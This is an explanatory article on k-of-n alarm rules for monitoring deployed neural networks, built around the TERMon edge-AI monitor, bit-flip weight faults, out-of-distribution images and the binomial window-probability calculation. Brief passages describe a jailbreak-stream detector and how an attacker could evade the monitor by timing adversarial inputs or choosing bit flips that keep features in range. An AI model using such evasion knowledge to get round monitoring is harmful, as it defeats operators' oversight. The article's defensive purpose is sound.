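# Setting a k-of-n alarm rule for persistent threats: detection delay, false alarms and the binomial calculation

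## What a k-of-n alarm rule does and which threats it suits

A k-of-n alarm rule raises an alarm when at least k of the last n yes-or-no verdicts are "yes". Radar engineers have used such rules since the 1950s, quality engineers apply them to production lines, and cloud monitoring services offer them as a standard setting. The rule also suits machine-learning models in operation, where a detector checks each *inference* (one run of a trained model on one input) for signs that something has gone wrong.

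Such a detector sometimes marks healthy inferences as abnormal. If it does so 1% of the time and the model processes 30 camera frames a second, it marks a healthy frame about every three seconds, or some 26,000 times a day. No operator can restart a device or send out a technician that often. Widening the detector's limits reduces these false marks, but the detector then misses more real faults. If a fault persists from frame to frame, the operator can instead hold back the alarm until a second mark closely follows the first.

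In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) chose the smallest useful k-of-n rule, two-of-three, for a hardware monitor for edge AI, meaning models that run on a device near the sensor rather than in a data centre. They argue that halting the model or restoring its weights has a high overhead on a satellite or remote sensing platform, so a monitor should not trigger either without good reason.

Several terms that people often use loosely have distinct meanings in the calculations. A *flag* is the detector's verdict on one inference, 1 for abnormal and 0 for normal, and "to flag" an inference means to give it a 1. A *false positive* is a 1 on a healthy inference. An *alarm* is the output of the k-of-n rule, and a *false alarm* is an alarm while the system is healthy. The *healthy flag rate*, p0, is the probability that the detector flags a healthy inference. The *threat flag rate*, p1, is the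 probability that it flags an inference while a given threat is active. A detector has one p0 for a given stream of healthy inputs but many values of p1, because it flags more inferences from a badly damaged model than from a slightly damaged one.

The last n inferences form the *window*. The *window probability* is the probability that a full window contains at least k flags. Two other quantities matter to the operator over a longer run. *Detection delay* is the number of inferences from the start of a threat to the alarm. *Mean time to false alarm*, which statisticians call the average run length, is the expected number of healthy inferences before the first alarm.

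### The algorithm, run by hand

The rule needs n bits of memory and a counter. After each inference it goes through three steps:

1. Shift the contents of an n-place register by one place, so that the oldest flag drops out, and write the newest flag into the free place.
2. Count the 1s in the register.
3. Raise the alarm if the count is k or more.

Here is two-of-three on a string of ten flags, with an empty register at the start.

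| Inference | Flag | Register (oldest to newest) | Count | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 1 0 1 | 2 | yes |
| 8 | 1 | 0 1 1 | 2 | yes |
| 9 | 0 | 1 1 0 | 2 | yes |
| 10 | 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 | no |

The lone flag at inference 2 leaves the register without raising an alarm. The flags at 5 and 7 raise the alarm although inference 6 is clear, because the rule does not require consecutive flags. The alarm condition still holds at inference 9, although that inference is clear. If a threat began at inference 5, the detection delay is three inferences (5, 6 and 7). If the register holds no flags when the threat begins, the delay is at least k inferences, here two. A false positive just before the threat can shorten it to one.

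Dillard (1970), in *Binary Detection of Randomly Occurring Signals*, described the same shift, count and comparison for naval radio receivers and explained why the window has to slide. Textbook detection theory mostly assumes that all n observations contain the signal or that none does, which requires the receiver to know when a signal would arrive. If the signal may arrive at any time, the data change from noise to signal at an unknown point, and the receiver can handle this by making a new decision after every observation. With separate blocks of three (inferences 1–3, 4–6, 7–9), the alarm in the table would come only at inference 9, two inferences later than with the sliding window.

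In the table, inferences 7, 8 and 9 could count as three alarms or as one. Dillard counted a decision at every observation, but noted that some other authors count only the moment when the total rises to the threshold. Anyone comparing published false-alarm rates has to check which convention applies, because two adjacent flags are enough to satisfy a two-of-three rule in two consecutive windows, which could count as one alarm or two. For a real device, the count depends on its *reset policy*, which determines what happens to the stored flags and the alarm signal after an alarm.

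Dillard's definition of a false alarm also differs slightly from the one above. He counted an alarm as a correct detection if even one observation in the window contained signal, including windows that the signal was already leaving. After somebody repairs a model, flags from before the repair can remain in the register and raise an alarm. Dillard would count that alarm as a detection, but it is a false alarm for the operator, whose model is now healthy. Clearing the register during the repair prevents it.

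### Where the rule comes from

By 1970 radar and communications engineers had several names for the method, and Dillard lists "binary integration", "k out of n detection", "double-threshold detection" and "coincidence detection". The works he cites include Peter Swerling's 1952 RAND Corporation memorandum on the double-threshold method, J. V. Harrington's 1955 analysis of binary integration, and Mischa Schwartz's *A Coincidence Procedure for Signal Detection* from December 1956. "Double threshold" is the most descriptive name, because one threshold turns each measurement into a 0 or a 1 and a second applies to the count of 1s. Changing one threshold alters the best value for the other. Radar trackers still use the rule to decide whether a series of echoes is a real aircraft, typically requiring an echo in three of the last five sweeps.

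Quality control developed the same kind of rule independently. A Shewhart control chart plots measurements from a production process against limits, commonly three standard deviations either side of the centre line. A single point beyond these limits signals a fault, but a small lasting shift can go unnoticed for a long time. Engineers therefore added "runs rules", such as the second of the widely used *Western Electric rules*, which signals when two out of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the centre line on the same side. In *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, Champ and Woodall (1987) used Markov chains (models in which the next state depends only on the present one) to compute exactly how long such charts run before they signal.

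Results for k-of-n rules on control charts do not carry over directly to AI monitors, because the two use the rule in opposite ways. On a chart, the runs rules are added to the three-sigma limit, so they increase the number of false signals. A healthy, normally distributed process crosses that limit about once in 370 points, but using all four Western Electric rules raises the rate of false signals to about once in 92. In a monitor such as TERMon, the two-of-three rule replaces the single flag as the alarm trigger, so false alarms become rarer.

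Amazon's cloud monitoring service, CloudWatch, offers the rule as an "M out of N" alarm. In AWS's *Alarm evaluation*, k is "Datapoints to Alarm" and n is "Evaluation Periods", and the data points that breach the threshold need not be consecutive. In AWS's example, a two-of-three alarm on processor load with five-minute periods goes off if the load exceeds the threshold in two of the last three periods. If data points are missing soon after a user creates an alarm, CloudWatch fetches older ones from before the alarm existed, provided the metric was already reporting. A monitor that starts with an empty register has no such history, so its first few inferences are less likely to raise an alarm than later ones.

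### Two out of three sensors is a different rule

Safety engineers use nearly the same words for an arrangement that has no memory of earlier signals. *2oo3*, a reference entry from the functional-safety company exida, describes a circuit that has three independent inputs, such as sensors, and calls for a shutdown when any two of them signal. Electronic Design describes a version common in chemical, power and nuclear plants. Three identical instruments measure the same temperature, pressure or level, and the plant trips only if at least two readings are past the limit. For inputs A, B and C, PTC's *Voting Gate* gives the logic as (A * B) + (B * C) + (C * A), with * for "and" and + for "or". The input events may begin at different times, but they must be present at the same time.

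The same three-input gate computes the rule over time if A, B and C are the current flag and the two before it. The two arrangements protect against different problems. With three sensors, one can fail dangerously and the other two still shut the plant down, which is why exida rates the design as tolerant of a single fault. Three flags from one detector offer no such protection, because a broken detector will be wrong all three times. Three sensors can all register a momentary event, however, whereas a vote over time needs the event to last. A device can use both, with three sensors voting on each reading and a k-of-n rule applied to the results. A specification that reads only "two-out-of-three" could mean either arrangement.

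### Persistent and transient threats

Waiting for a second flag helps only if the cause is still present at the second inference. Sateesan and Dushku distinguish threats by whether they persist in this way. A *persistent threat* changes the deployed model, or the process that produces its inputs, and stays active over many inferences. For example, a flipped bit in a stored weight remains in use until somebody restores the weight or reloads the model, and a degrading sensor keeps delivering distorted images. A *transient threat* affects only one inference. Their examples are an isolated input unlike the training data and a single adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it.

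Repeated flags are stronger evidence of a persistent threat than a single flag. Suppose p0 = 1% and a persistent threat has p1 = 50%. A flag on one given inference is then 50 times as probable with the threat as without it. Flags on two given inferences have a probability of 0.25 with the threat and 0.0001 without it, a ratio of 2,500. This assumes that flags are independent, so an error on one inference does not make an error on the next more likely. That assumption can fail on real camera streams.

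After a transient threat, the next inference is healthy again and its chance of being flagged returns to 1%. Even if the detector is certain to flag the bad inference, a two-of-three rule raises an alarm only if a false positive also falls on one of the two inferences before it or the two after, which has a probability of about 4%. A k-of-n rule with k of 2 or more is therefore nearly useless against single bad inputs, and designers still need the individual flag for them. TERMon's circuit outputs both the flag and the alarm, so a designer can attach a minor response to the flag, such as discarding that one prediction, and keep a more disruptive response for the alarm.

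A persistent threat must also raise the flag rate for a k-of-n rule to detect it. Sateesan and Dushku note that a persistent anomaly need not cause a flag, or even a wrong answer, on every inference. If a corrupted weight leaves all the monitored quantities unchanged, p1 equals p0, and no choice of k and n can distinguish the damaged model from the intact one. Harmless bit flips behaved this way in their experiments. They consider this an advantage because it avoids an unnecessary recovery, though an operator who needs to know about every change to the weights would also want an integrity check. Some lasting changes in the input raise the flag rate only moderately. Any single flag is then weak evidence, but Sateesan and Dushku argue that flags collected over a window can still reveal the change.

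Whether an attack counts as persistent can depend on what the detector measures. A jailbreak prompt, which tricks a language model into a harmful answer, is a single input, but an attacker who keeps using one technique produces a stream of similar prompts. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) look for streams that no known attack technique explains. Their detector, Persist-3, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only when the average exceeds a threshold three times in a row, which is a k-of-n rule with k = n = 3. They report that known techniques tend to produce isolated crossings and unknown ones consecutive crossings. Three crossings in a row are weaker evidence than three independent flags, because each average shares nine of its ten prompts with the next.

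An attacker who knows the rule can also deliberately keep a threat transient. Under a two-of-three rule, an attacker who sends an adversarial input only at every third inference never causes two flags in the same window. Sateesan and Dushku exclude this case by assuming an attacker who knows the model in full but does not use the monitor's features or decision rule.

### How TERMon produces its flags

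The k-of-n rule works with flags from any source, but p0 and p1 depend entirely on that source. TERMon derives each flag from eight numbers, or *features*, that summarise one inference. The test model is a small neural network that sorts the images of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten classes. Two features are the mean and standard deviation of the input image's values. Three describe the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next: the mean and the share of zeros at the first convolutional layer, and the largest value at the first fully connected layer. The last three are the output's top-class probability, its lead over the runner-up, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the ten classes.

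Before deployment, Sateesan and Dushku ran 50,000 clean training images through the intact model and grouped the results by predicted class. They set a trusted range for each feature in each class, from the α/(2d) quantile to the 1 − α/(2d) quantile, where α is the false-positive budget and d is the number of features. With α = 1% and d = 8, each range excludes 0.0625% of the clean values at either end. The sixteen tails add up to 1%, so at most about 1% of the calibration images are flagged, and fewer if some fall outside several ranges at once. Each limit is based on few extreme values, since only about three images per class lie beyond it if the predictions spread evenly over the classes, with 5,000 images in each.

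The monitor compares the eight features with the ranges for the predicted class and flags the inference if any feature lies outside its range. Sateesan and Dushku preferred this test to a summed score because the damage from corrupted weights is often concentrated in a few unusually large activations, which a sum over eight features would dilute. Because each class has its own ranges, the monitor can catch an inference whose features would be ordinary for another class but not for the predicted one.

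The hardware runs the range test without arithmetic on the features. It compares each feature with 20 stored thresholds, two per class, and joins the results into a 160-bit string. Each class has a stored pattern of the same length, with "don't care" positions where a value can fall on either side of a threshold and still be in range. The hardware raises a flag when the string doesn't match the predicted class's pattern. This encoding gave the same verdict as the plain range test on every inference that Sateesan and Dushku evaluated.

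The circuit produces the flag two clock cycles after it receives the features, then shifts the flag into a three-stage history register. When two of the three stages hold a 1, the circuit sends an interrupt to the processor and a signal to an external safety controller. In the prototype, the neural network and feature calculations still run in software on that same processor, and only the decision logic runs in separate hardware. Sateesan and Dushku chose two-of-three for its short detection delay. They keep the rule separate from the range test, so operators can change k and n without refitting the ranges.

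## Measuring how often healthy and threatened inferences are flagged

The healthy flag rate, p0, is the fraction of inferences the detector flags when the intact model runs on healthy inputs. Measuring the threatened rate, p1, requires creating the threat, for instance by flipping bits in the stored weights, then running the model again and computing the same fraction. The detector's settings have to be identical in the two runs, because wider limits lower both rates.

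The healthy inputs should be new to the detector. A count on the 50,000 training images that set TERMon's ranges would mostly reproduce the 1% budget, and networks tend to be more confident on their training images than on new ones. Sateesan and Dushku measured p0 on 8,000 separate test images and found 1.03%, or about 82 flags. Their network has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 0.6 million weights. It classifies 84.0% of test images correctly, and its errors on the other 16.0% still count as healthy inferences because nothing has damaged the model or its inputs.

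The measurements should also use the exact version of the detector that will go into service. An earlier encoding of TERMon compared the features with equally spaced thresholds, so it had to round each range outwards to the nearest threshold. On one badly damaged model, the flag rate was 2.0% with those thresholds and 66.6% with the final ones.

### Damaged weights

To measure p1 for weight faults, Sateesan and Dushku flipped randomly chosen bits in the network's 32-bit floating-point (FP32) weights. They ran three series with different random seeds, labelled A, B and C here. Within each series they kept the earlier flips and added new ones, producing models with 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips. They ran all 18 corrupted models on the same 8,000 test images. Each cell below gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, and then the flag rate.

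| Bits flipped | Series A | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.0; 1.0% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 50 | 49.6; 66.6% | 72.7; 100% | −0.1; 1.0% |
| 100 | 49.6; 66.5% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6; 66.6% | 73.3; 100% | 0.0; 1.1% |
| 500 | 61.8; 81.4% | 73.3; 100% | 73.7; 100% |

Eight of the models were harmless. Their accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, and TERMon flagged 1.0 to 1.1% of their inferences, about the same as for the intact network. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 points, and TERMon flagged 66.5 to 100% of their inferences, with a mean of 88.1%. A loss of 73.7 points leaves an accuracy of about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

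The number of flipped bits is a poor guide to the damage, since ten flips ruined the network in series B and 200 did nothing in series C. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) showed in *Terminal Brain Damage* why the position of the bit matters more. An FP32 number has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set its scale and 23 mantissa bits that set its digits. In their example, flipping one mantissa bit changes 0.15625 to 0.15625828, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 1.25 × 2^125, a number with 38 digits. They estimated that 41 to 47% of the weights in the CIFAR-10 networks they studied had at least one bit whose flip alone would cut accuracy by more than a tenth. If each of those weights has one such bit among its 32, roughly one random flip in 70 does serious damage.

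The table is consistent with damage from rare, single flips. The harm began between the 2nd and 10th flip in series B, between the 11th and 50th in series A, and between the 201st and 500th in series C. The nearly identical results for series A at 50, 100 and 200 flips suggest that one damaging flip accounts for all three. The 18 models therefore amount to far fewer than 18 independent samples. They come from three independent series, and only series A produced a harmful model with a flag rate below 100%.

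Sateesan and Dushku repeated the experiment with weights in an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8). In this format, the intact network had an accuracy of 83.75% and a p0 of 0.93%. Thirteen of the 18 models were harmless and had flag rates near p0. The other five each lost 73.8 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged every one of their inferences.

All five harmful FP8 models contained a weight that had become NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. Their format, E4M3, makes this type of failure more likely to stand out. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines E4M3 with no infinities and a largest value of 448, so a flipped bit cannot create the enormous weights possible in FP32. The format has one NaN pattern for each sign, with the remaining seven bits all set to 1. A stored weight of 1.875 already has six of those bits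 set and becomes NaN if its top exponent bit flips. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, whatever the image, and a NaN feature fails every comparison with a range limit. This probably explains the 100% flag rate, which therefore applies to total failures and not to milder FP8 faults.

In one FP8 series, the network was ruined at 100 flips, normal at 200 and ruined again at 500. If the flips were cumulative, one of the second hundred must have hit the weight that had ruined the network and turned it back into a number. With 0.6 million weights, the chance of that second hit is about 1 in 6,000, so either the series was not strictly cumulative or the published table contains an error.

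Even 500 random flips barely affected accuracy when weights were stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, so Sateesan and Dushku had too few harmful cases to measure p1. Deliberate flips can still damage integer networks, and clipping extreme activations did not reduce the success of the attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026).

### Changed images

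Sateesan and Dushku also tested the intact network on images unlike those it had trained on. TERMon flagged 13.6% of the images in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that contains none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ordinary test images, at five levels of severity. At the highest level, TERMon flagged 76.2% of images with reduced contrast, 15.3% with fog, 5.7% with changed brightness, 5.1% with impulse noise and 4.1% with snow. It flagged less than 2.3% for each of the other ten kinds, including blur and compression.

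Contrast stands out because it directly changes one of the eight features, the standard deviation of the image's values. A detector using only this feature flagged 82.4% of the low-contrast images at the same false-positive rate. Most other corruptions change several features slightly but don't move any feature outside its range.

Using more features of the network's activations barely improved detection of SVHN images. For comparison, Sateesan and Dushku used a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of features lies from its usual values while allowing for correlations between them. It flagged 4.9% of SVHN images with TERMon's eight features and 5.4% with 232 features. They found that some ordinary CIFAR-10 images are hard for the network and produce the same uncertain outputs as SVHN's house numbers, so the two groups overlap.

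A detector can have a high AUROC but a low p1, so a published AUROC can't replace measuring p1 at the threshold the detector actually uses. The entropy of the network's output, used alone, has an AUROC of 0.836 on SVHN, meaning that a random SVHN image scores higher than a random clean image 83.6% of the time. But at a threshold that flags 1% of clean images, it flags only 2.8% of SVHN images.

A window can help detect these changes if they last. A dirty lens or failing sensor can reduce contrast in every frame, fog can last for hours, and a camera moved to a new site may see unfamiliar scenes from then on. For a steady stream of images like those in SVHN, p1 would be about 13 times p0, so flags would accumulate much faster than on healthy images. A single house number in an otherwise normal stream is only a transient threat. Blur from an out-of-focus lens also persists, but its flag rate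 is at most about twice p0, so a short window will rarely distinguish blurred images from healthy ones.

The adversarial examples were also single images. Sateesan and Dushku attacked 4,000 test images with two standard methods that use the network's weights, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one change in the direction that most increases the network's error, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps (ten here). FGSM made the network misclassify 3,233 images, and PGD 3,339. TERMon flagged 1.3% of these successful FGSM examples and 16.1% of the PGD ones.

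With 3,233 images, the FGSM rate has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, so it is indistinguishable from p0. Even a continuous FGSM attack would produce almost no flags in a window. A continuous PGD attack would raise the flag rate, partly because a successful attack changes the predicted class, which changes the ranges TERMon applies. When Sateesan and Dushku used one set of ranges for all classes, the PGD rate fell to 4.1%.

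### Which threat should set p1

These experiments give values of p1 from about 1% to 100%, but the calculation of detection delay needs a single figure. *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data* (Crowder, 2023) addresses the same choice for pass/fail tests of ageing components at Sandia National Laboratories. It defines p1 as the minimum unacceptable defect rate, which the monitor must detect quickly. Choosing p1 therefore means deciding what defect rate requires action, and the choice does not depend on the average rate among past failures. For one expensive electronic part, Crowder set p0 at 0.5% and p1 at 5%.

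For an AI monitor, the equivalent is the flag rate of the weakest threat that matters, which excludes harmless bit flips. Among the harmful FP32 models, the lowest rate is 66.5% and the mean is 88.1%. If flags are independent, the first two inferences after the damage are both flagged 78% of the time at the mean rate but only 44% of the time at the lowest. A rule that looks fast enough on average could therefore be too slow for the fault in series A. An operator who also needs an alarm for a lasting change of scene has to design for a rate closer to 13.6%.

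The 66.5% figure comes from 8,000 images, so its margin of error for that particular damaged model is only about one percentage point, but the uncertainty about other faults is much larger. Sateesan and Dushku describe TERMon's detection as proportional to a fault's impact, and the results for the harmful models, which lost 49.6, 61.8 and about 73 points of accuracy, support this. However, no FP32 model in the experiment lost between 0.1 and 49.6 points, so the flag rate for a 10-point loss, which many operators would want to know about, could lie anywhere between the rates for the two groups. Even for severe faults, three series are a small sample. By symmetry, a fourth series run in the same way would have up to a one-in-four chance of producing the lowest flag rate.

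Researchers who study hardware faults use far larger samples. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a single flipped bit changes a network's prediction, with a target error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. For the weights of ResNet8, a small image network, two earlier methods needed about 750,000 and 1.04 million trial faults. Their method needed 79,426, because it groups weights of similar value and takes more samples from the groups whose results are hardest to predict. That run took an hour and a half on one high-end graphics processor, so testing hundreds or thousands of independent faults is clearly feasible. A designer who needs p1 does not have to match the study's sample sizes, which were chosen to measure failure rates for each layer and bit position. For each fault, the designer would record the accuracy lost and the flag rate, discard the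 faults with a tolerable loss, and take p1 from the low end of the remaining flag rates.

Detection rates measured on random faults may also not hold for deliberate ones. Hong and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can choose which bit to flip from one who flips bits blindly, and the first can adjust the damage from slight to catastrophic. An attacker who knew TERMon's eight features could look for flips that reduce accuracy while keeping every feature in range. Sateesan and Dushku did not test this, and they list targeted flips, other network designs and other number formats as future work. They also exclude faults in the activations, the arithmetic units and the feature calculations. Their values of p1 apply to one small network with random weight faults, so a different model needs its own measurements.

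### Sampling error in p0

The estimate of p0 has a different weakness. Although 8,000 inferences sounds like a large sample, the estimate rests on only about 82 flags. For a measured rate p̂ from N independent inferences, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N).

With p̂ = 0.0103 and N = 8,000, the square root is 0.00113 and the interval runs from 0.81% to 1.25%. NIST's *Confidence intervals* recommends the Wilson interval instead:

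[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

This gives 0.83% to 1.28%, which is almost the same. The difference is larger for small samples. With one flag in 100 inferences, the usual formula gives an impossible lower limit of −0.95%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. For very small counts, NIST also describes an exact method based on the binomial distribution.

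A k-of-n rule magnifies this error. A false alarm requires k false positives close together, and the probability of k independent false positives is p0^k, so the mean time to false alarm is roughly proportional to 1/p0^k. The upper end of the first interval is about 1.54 times the lower end. This becomes a factor of about 2.4 in the mean time to false alarm for k = 2, and about 5.6 for k = 4.

Sateesan and Dushku suggest a four-of-six rule as a more cautious alternative to two-of-three, and calculate a mean time to false alarm of 9.2 million inferences for it. That figure assumes p0 is exactly 1.03%.

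| p0 | Mean time to false alarm, four-of-six |
|---|---|
| 0.81% | 23.9 million inferences |
| 1.03% | 9.2 million inferences |
| 1.25% | 4.3 million inferences |

Based on the Wilson limits, the 8,000 test images are compatible with anything from 3.9 million to 21.6 million healthy inferences between false alarms. Promising 9 million in a specification would therefore go beyond what the data can support. A cautious designer would use the upper limit for p0 and promise about 4 million. The eight harmless FP32 models also had flag rates of about 1%, but they do not narrow the range because they ran on the same 8,000 images.

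More healthy data would reduce this uncertainty. The relative error in p0 is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of flags, or 22% for 82 flags. Reducing it to 5% takes about 1,500 flags, or about 148,000 inferences at this rate. The mean time to false alarm for k = 4 would then be known to within about 20 to 25%. A camera at 30 frames a second produces that many frames in less than an hour and a half, but neighbouring frames resemble each other and so contain less information than the same number of separate photographs. The recording should also include the range of scenes and lighting in which the device will be used, since p0 can differ between them.

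A lower p0 is harder to measure because the same number of flags takes longer to collect. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, studied this problem for a control chart that keeps a running score of defective items. They found that an accurate estimate of a low p0 may need an unrealistically large sample. They recommend a Bayes estimator, which combines the count with what engineers already know about the process and gives a usable estimate even if the sample contains no defects. If the required sample is impractically large, they advise monitoring a continuous measurement instead of the yes-or-no result.

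## The probability that one window raises an alarm

A designer who has measured p0 and p1 can calculate how often a full window will meet the alarm rule. For two-of-three, this can be done by listing every case. Three inferences can produce eight strings of flags, and four of these contain at least two 1s. Suppose the detector flags each inference with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a string is then the product of p for each 1 and 1 − p for each 0.

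| Flags | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 1 0 | p²(1 − p) |
| 1 0 1 | p²(1 − p) |
| 0 1 1 | p²(1 − p) |
| 1 1 1 | p³ |

A window contains only one of these strings at a time, so their probabilities add up to the window probability:

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

Sateesan and Dushku use this formula for TERMon. On healthy inferences, with p0 = 0.0103, the first term is 0.000315 and the second is 0.000001, so P is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about one window in 3,200. Nearly all of the windows that raise these false alarms contain exactly two flags. For the weakest harmful weight fault, with p1 = 0.665, P is 0.739. For a steady stream of house-number photographs, with p1 = 0.136, P is 0.050.

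The same arithmetic explains the two-sigma limit in the second Western Electric rule. A healthy, normally distributed measurement lies more than two standard deviations above the centre line 2.28% of the time, so the probability that at least two of three do is 0.15%. Including the lower side doubles this to 0.31%, calculated from unrounded figures. This is close to the 0.27% chance that a single point crosses the three-sigma limits, so the two tests give similar numbers of false signals.

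### Any k and any n

For a longer window, listing the strings soon becomes tedious. A window of six has 64 of them. The binomial coefficient C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n − j)!) counts the ways to place j flags in n positions, and each such string has the probability p^j (1 − p)^(n−j). The window probability is the sum over every count that is high enough:

P = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), for j from k to n.

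For the four-of-six rule, C(6, 4) = 15, C(6, 5) = 6 and C(6, 6) = 1, so

P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

At p0 = 0.0103, this gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or one healthy window in about six million. The same formula applies to a threatened system, with a different value of p. Radar engineers also use the sum both ways, as MathWorks does in its documentation, once with the detection probability of a single pulse and once with its false-alarm probability.

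The sum depends on two assumptions. The first is that flags are independent. Sateesan and Dushku state it, but their data cannot show whether it holds for a camera stream, because their 8,000 test images are separate photographs with no order in time.

The second assumption is that p is constant. If it varies, using the average rate can underestimate the probability of a false alarm. Suppose a camera spends half its time on scenes where the detector flags 0.2% of healthy frames and half on scenes where it flags 1.86%. The average is still 1.03%, but if each kind of scene lasts for many frames, the average two-of-three window probability is 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 1.6 times what a constant 1.03% would give. This happens because the window probability is roughly proportional to p², so the difficult scenes add more false alarms than the easy ones save.

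Averaging the flag rate over threats causes an error in the other direction. The ten harmful FP32 models had a mean flag rate of 88.1%, which gives 0.961 in the two-of-three formula. Calculating P for each model and then averaging gives 0.913. The chance that a window raises no alarm is therefore 8.7%, more than twice the 3.9% calculated from the mean rate.

### The shape of the curve

Plotted against p, the window probability is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. To find where a two-of-three rule leaves the probability unchanged, set P equal to p:

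3p² − 2p³ = p, which factorises to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0.

The 2-of-3 rule leaves the probability p unchanged at 0, ½ and 1. It lowers p between 0 and ½ and raises it between ½ and 1. A detector with p0 near 0 and p1 near 1 therefore benefits, because the rule moves the two rates further apart. The slope of the curve is 6p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and peaks at 1.5 when p = ½.

| Flag rate of one inference | Two-of-three | Four-of-six |
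|---|---|---|
| 1.03% (healthy) | 0.032% | 0.000017% |
| 13.6% (house numbers) | 5.0% | 0.41% |
| 50% | 50% | 34.4% |
| 66.5% (weakest harmful fault) | 73.9% | 67.7% |
| 81.4% (series A after 500 flips) | 90.9% | 91.8% |

The four-of-six curve crosses P = p at about 65%, and the detection rate for the weakest harmful fault is only just above that, so the rule gives it little advantage over a single inference. At 81.4%, four-of-six is more likely than two-of-three to raise an alarm in a single full window, but it needs six inferences to fill that window instead of three.

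MathWorks notes that binary integration can achieve a desired detection probability even when the probability on each pulse is significantly lower. For these two rules, this is true only when the probability for one inference is above the crossover. The house-number stream is well below it, so a two-of-three rule reduces the detection probability from 13.6% for one inference to 5.0% for one window.

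The rule still helps with this weak threat because it reduces the healthy stream's rate much more than the threatened stream's. A window from the house-number stream is 160 times as likely to raise an alarm as a healthy window, while a single inference from that stream is 13 times as likely to be flagged as a healthy one. Suppose an operator thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a camera is now seeing unfamiliar scenes. A flag on one randomly chosen inference raises that chance to 1.3%, while an alarm from one randomly chosen window raises it to about 14%. With four-of-six, the ratio for windows is about 25,000, but only one threatened window in 245 raises an alarm, so the higher ratio is useful only if the threat lasts long enough to fill many windows.

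Setting k to 1 has the opposite effect. A one-of-three rule catches more of the threat than a single inference does, but separates it less well from normal operation. It would raise an alarm in 35.5% of windows from the house-number stream and 3.1% of healthy windows. The ratio of these two rates is 11.6, compared with 13.2 for a single inference.

### What k and n each do

When p is small, the first term of the sum dominates and the factors of 1 − p are close to 1. The window probability is then approximately

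P ≈ C(n, k) p^k.

Counting sets of positions gives the same result. A window raises an alarm if every position in some set of k is flagged. There are C(n, k) such sets, and each is fully flagged with probability p^k. Adding their probabilities counts a window with more than k flags several times, so the approximation is never too low, which is the safe direction of error for false alarms.

The approximation's relative error is about k(n − k)p/(k + 1) when p is small. At p0 = 0.0103, the error is 0.7% for two-of-three and 1.7% for four-of-six, far below the sampling error in p0. For two-of-three, the approximation is 10% too high at p = 0.136, and at p = 0.665 it gives 1.33, which is impossible for a probability. The approximation is therefore suitable for p0 and weak threats, but strong threats need the full sum.

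In this approximation, k is the power to which p is raised, while n affects only the multiplier C(n, k). The full sum gives these window probabilities for TERMon's healthy rate:

| | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| k = 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| k = 4 | – | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

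Widening the window from three to six inferences while keeping k at 2 makes a false alarm about five times as likely, because C(n, k) rises from 3 to 15. Raising k from 2 to 4 in the window of six reduces the probability by a factor of about 9,300. Each extra required flag multiplies the probability by roughly p(n − k)/(k + 1), where k is the value before the increase. With p near 1%, this changes the probability more than any modest change in n would.

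The approximation also shows why the ratio of alarm probabilities between threatened and healthy windows grows with k. If both rates are small, C(n, k) cancels and the ratio is about (p1/p0)^k. For the house-number stream, this gives 13.2², or 174, slightly above the exact 160 because 13.6% is not very small. Widening the window raises both alarm probabilities by about the same factor, so it barely changes the ratio.

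For k = 1, the approximation reduces to np, which also appears in Purdue University's lecture notes on radar detection. The chance of a false alarm is then proportional to both the number of pulses and the false-alarm rate of each pulse.

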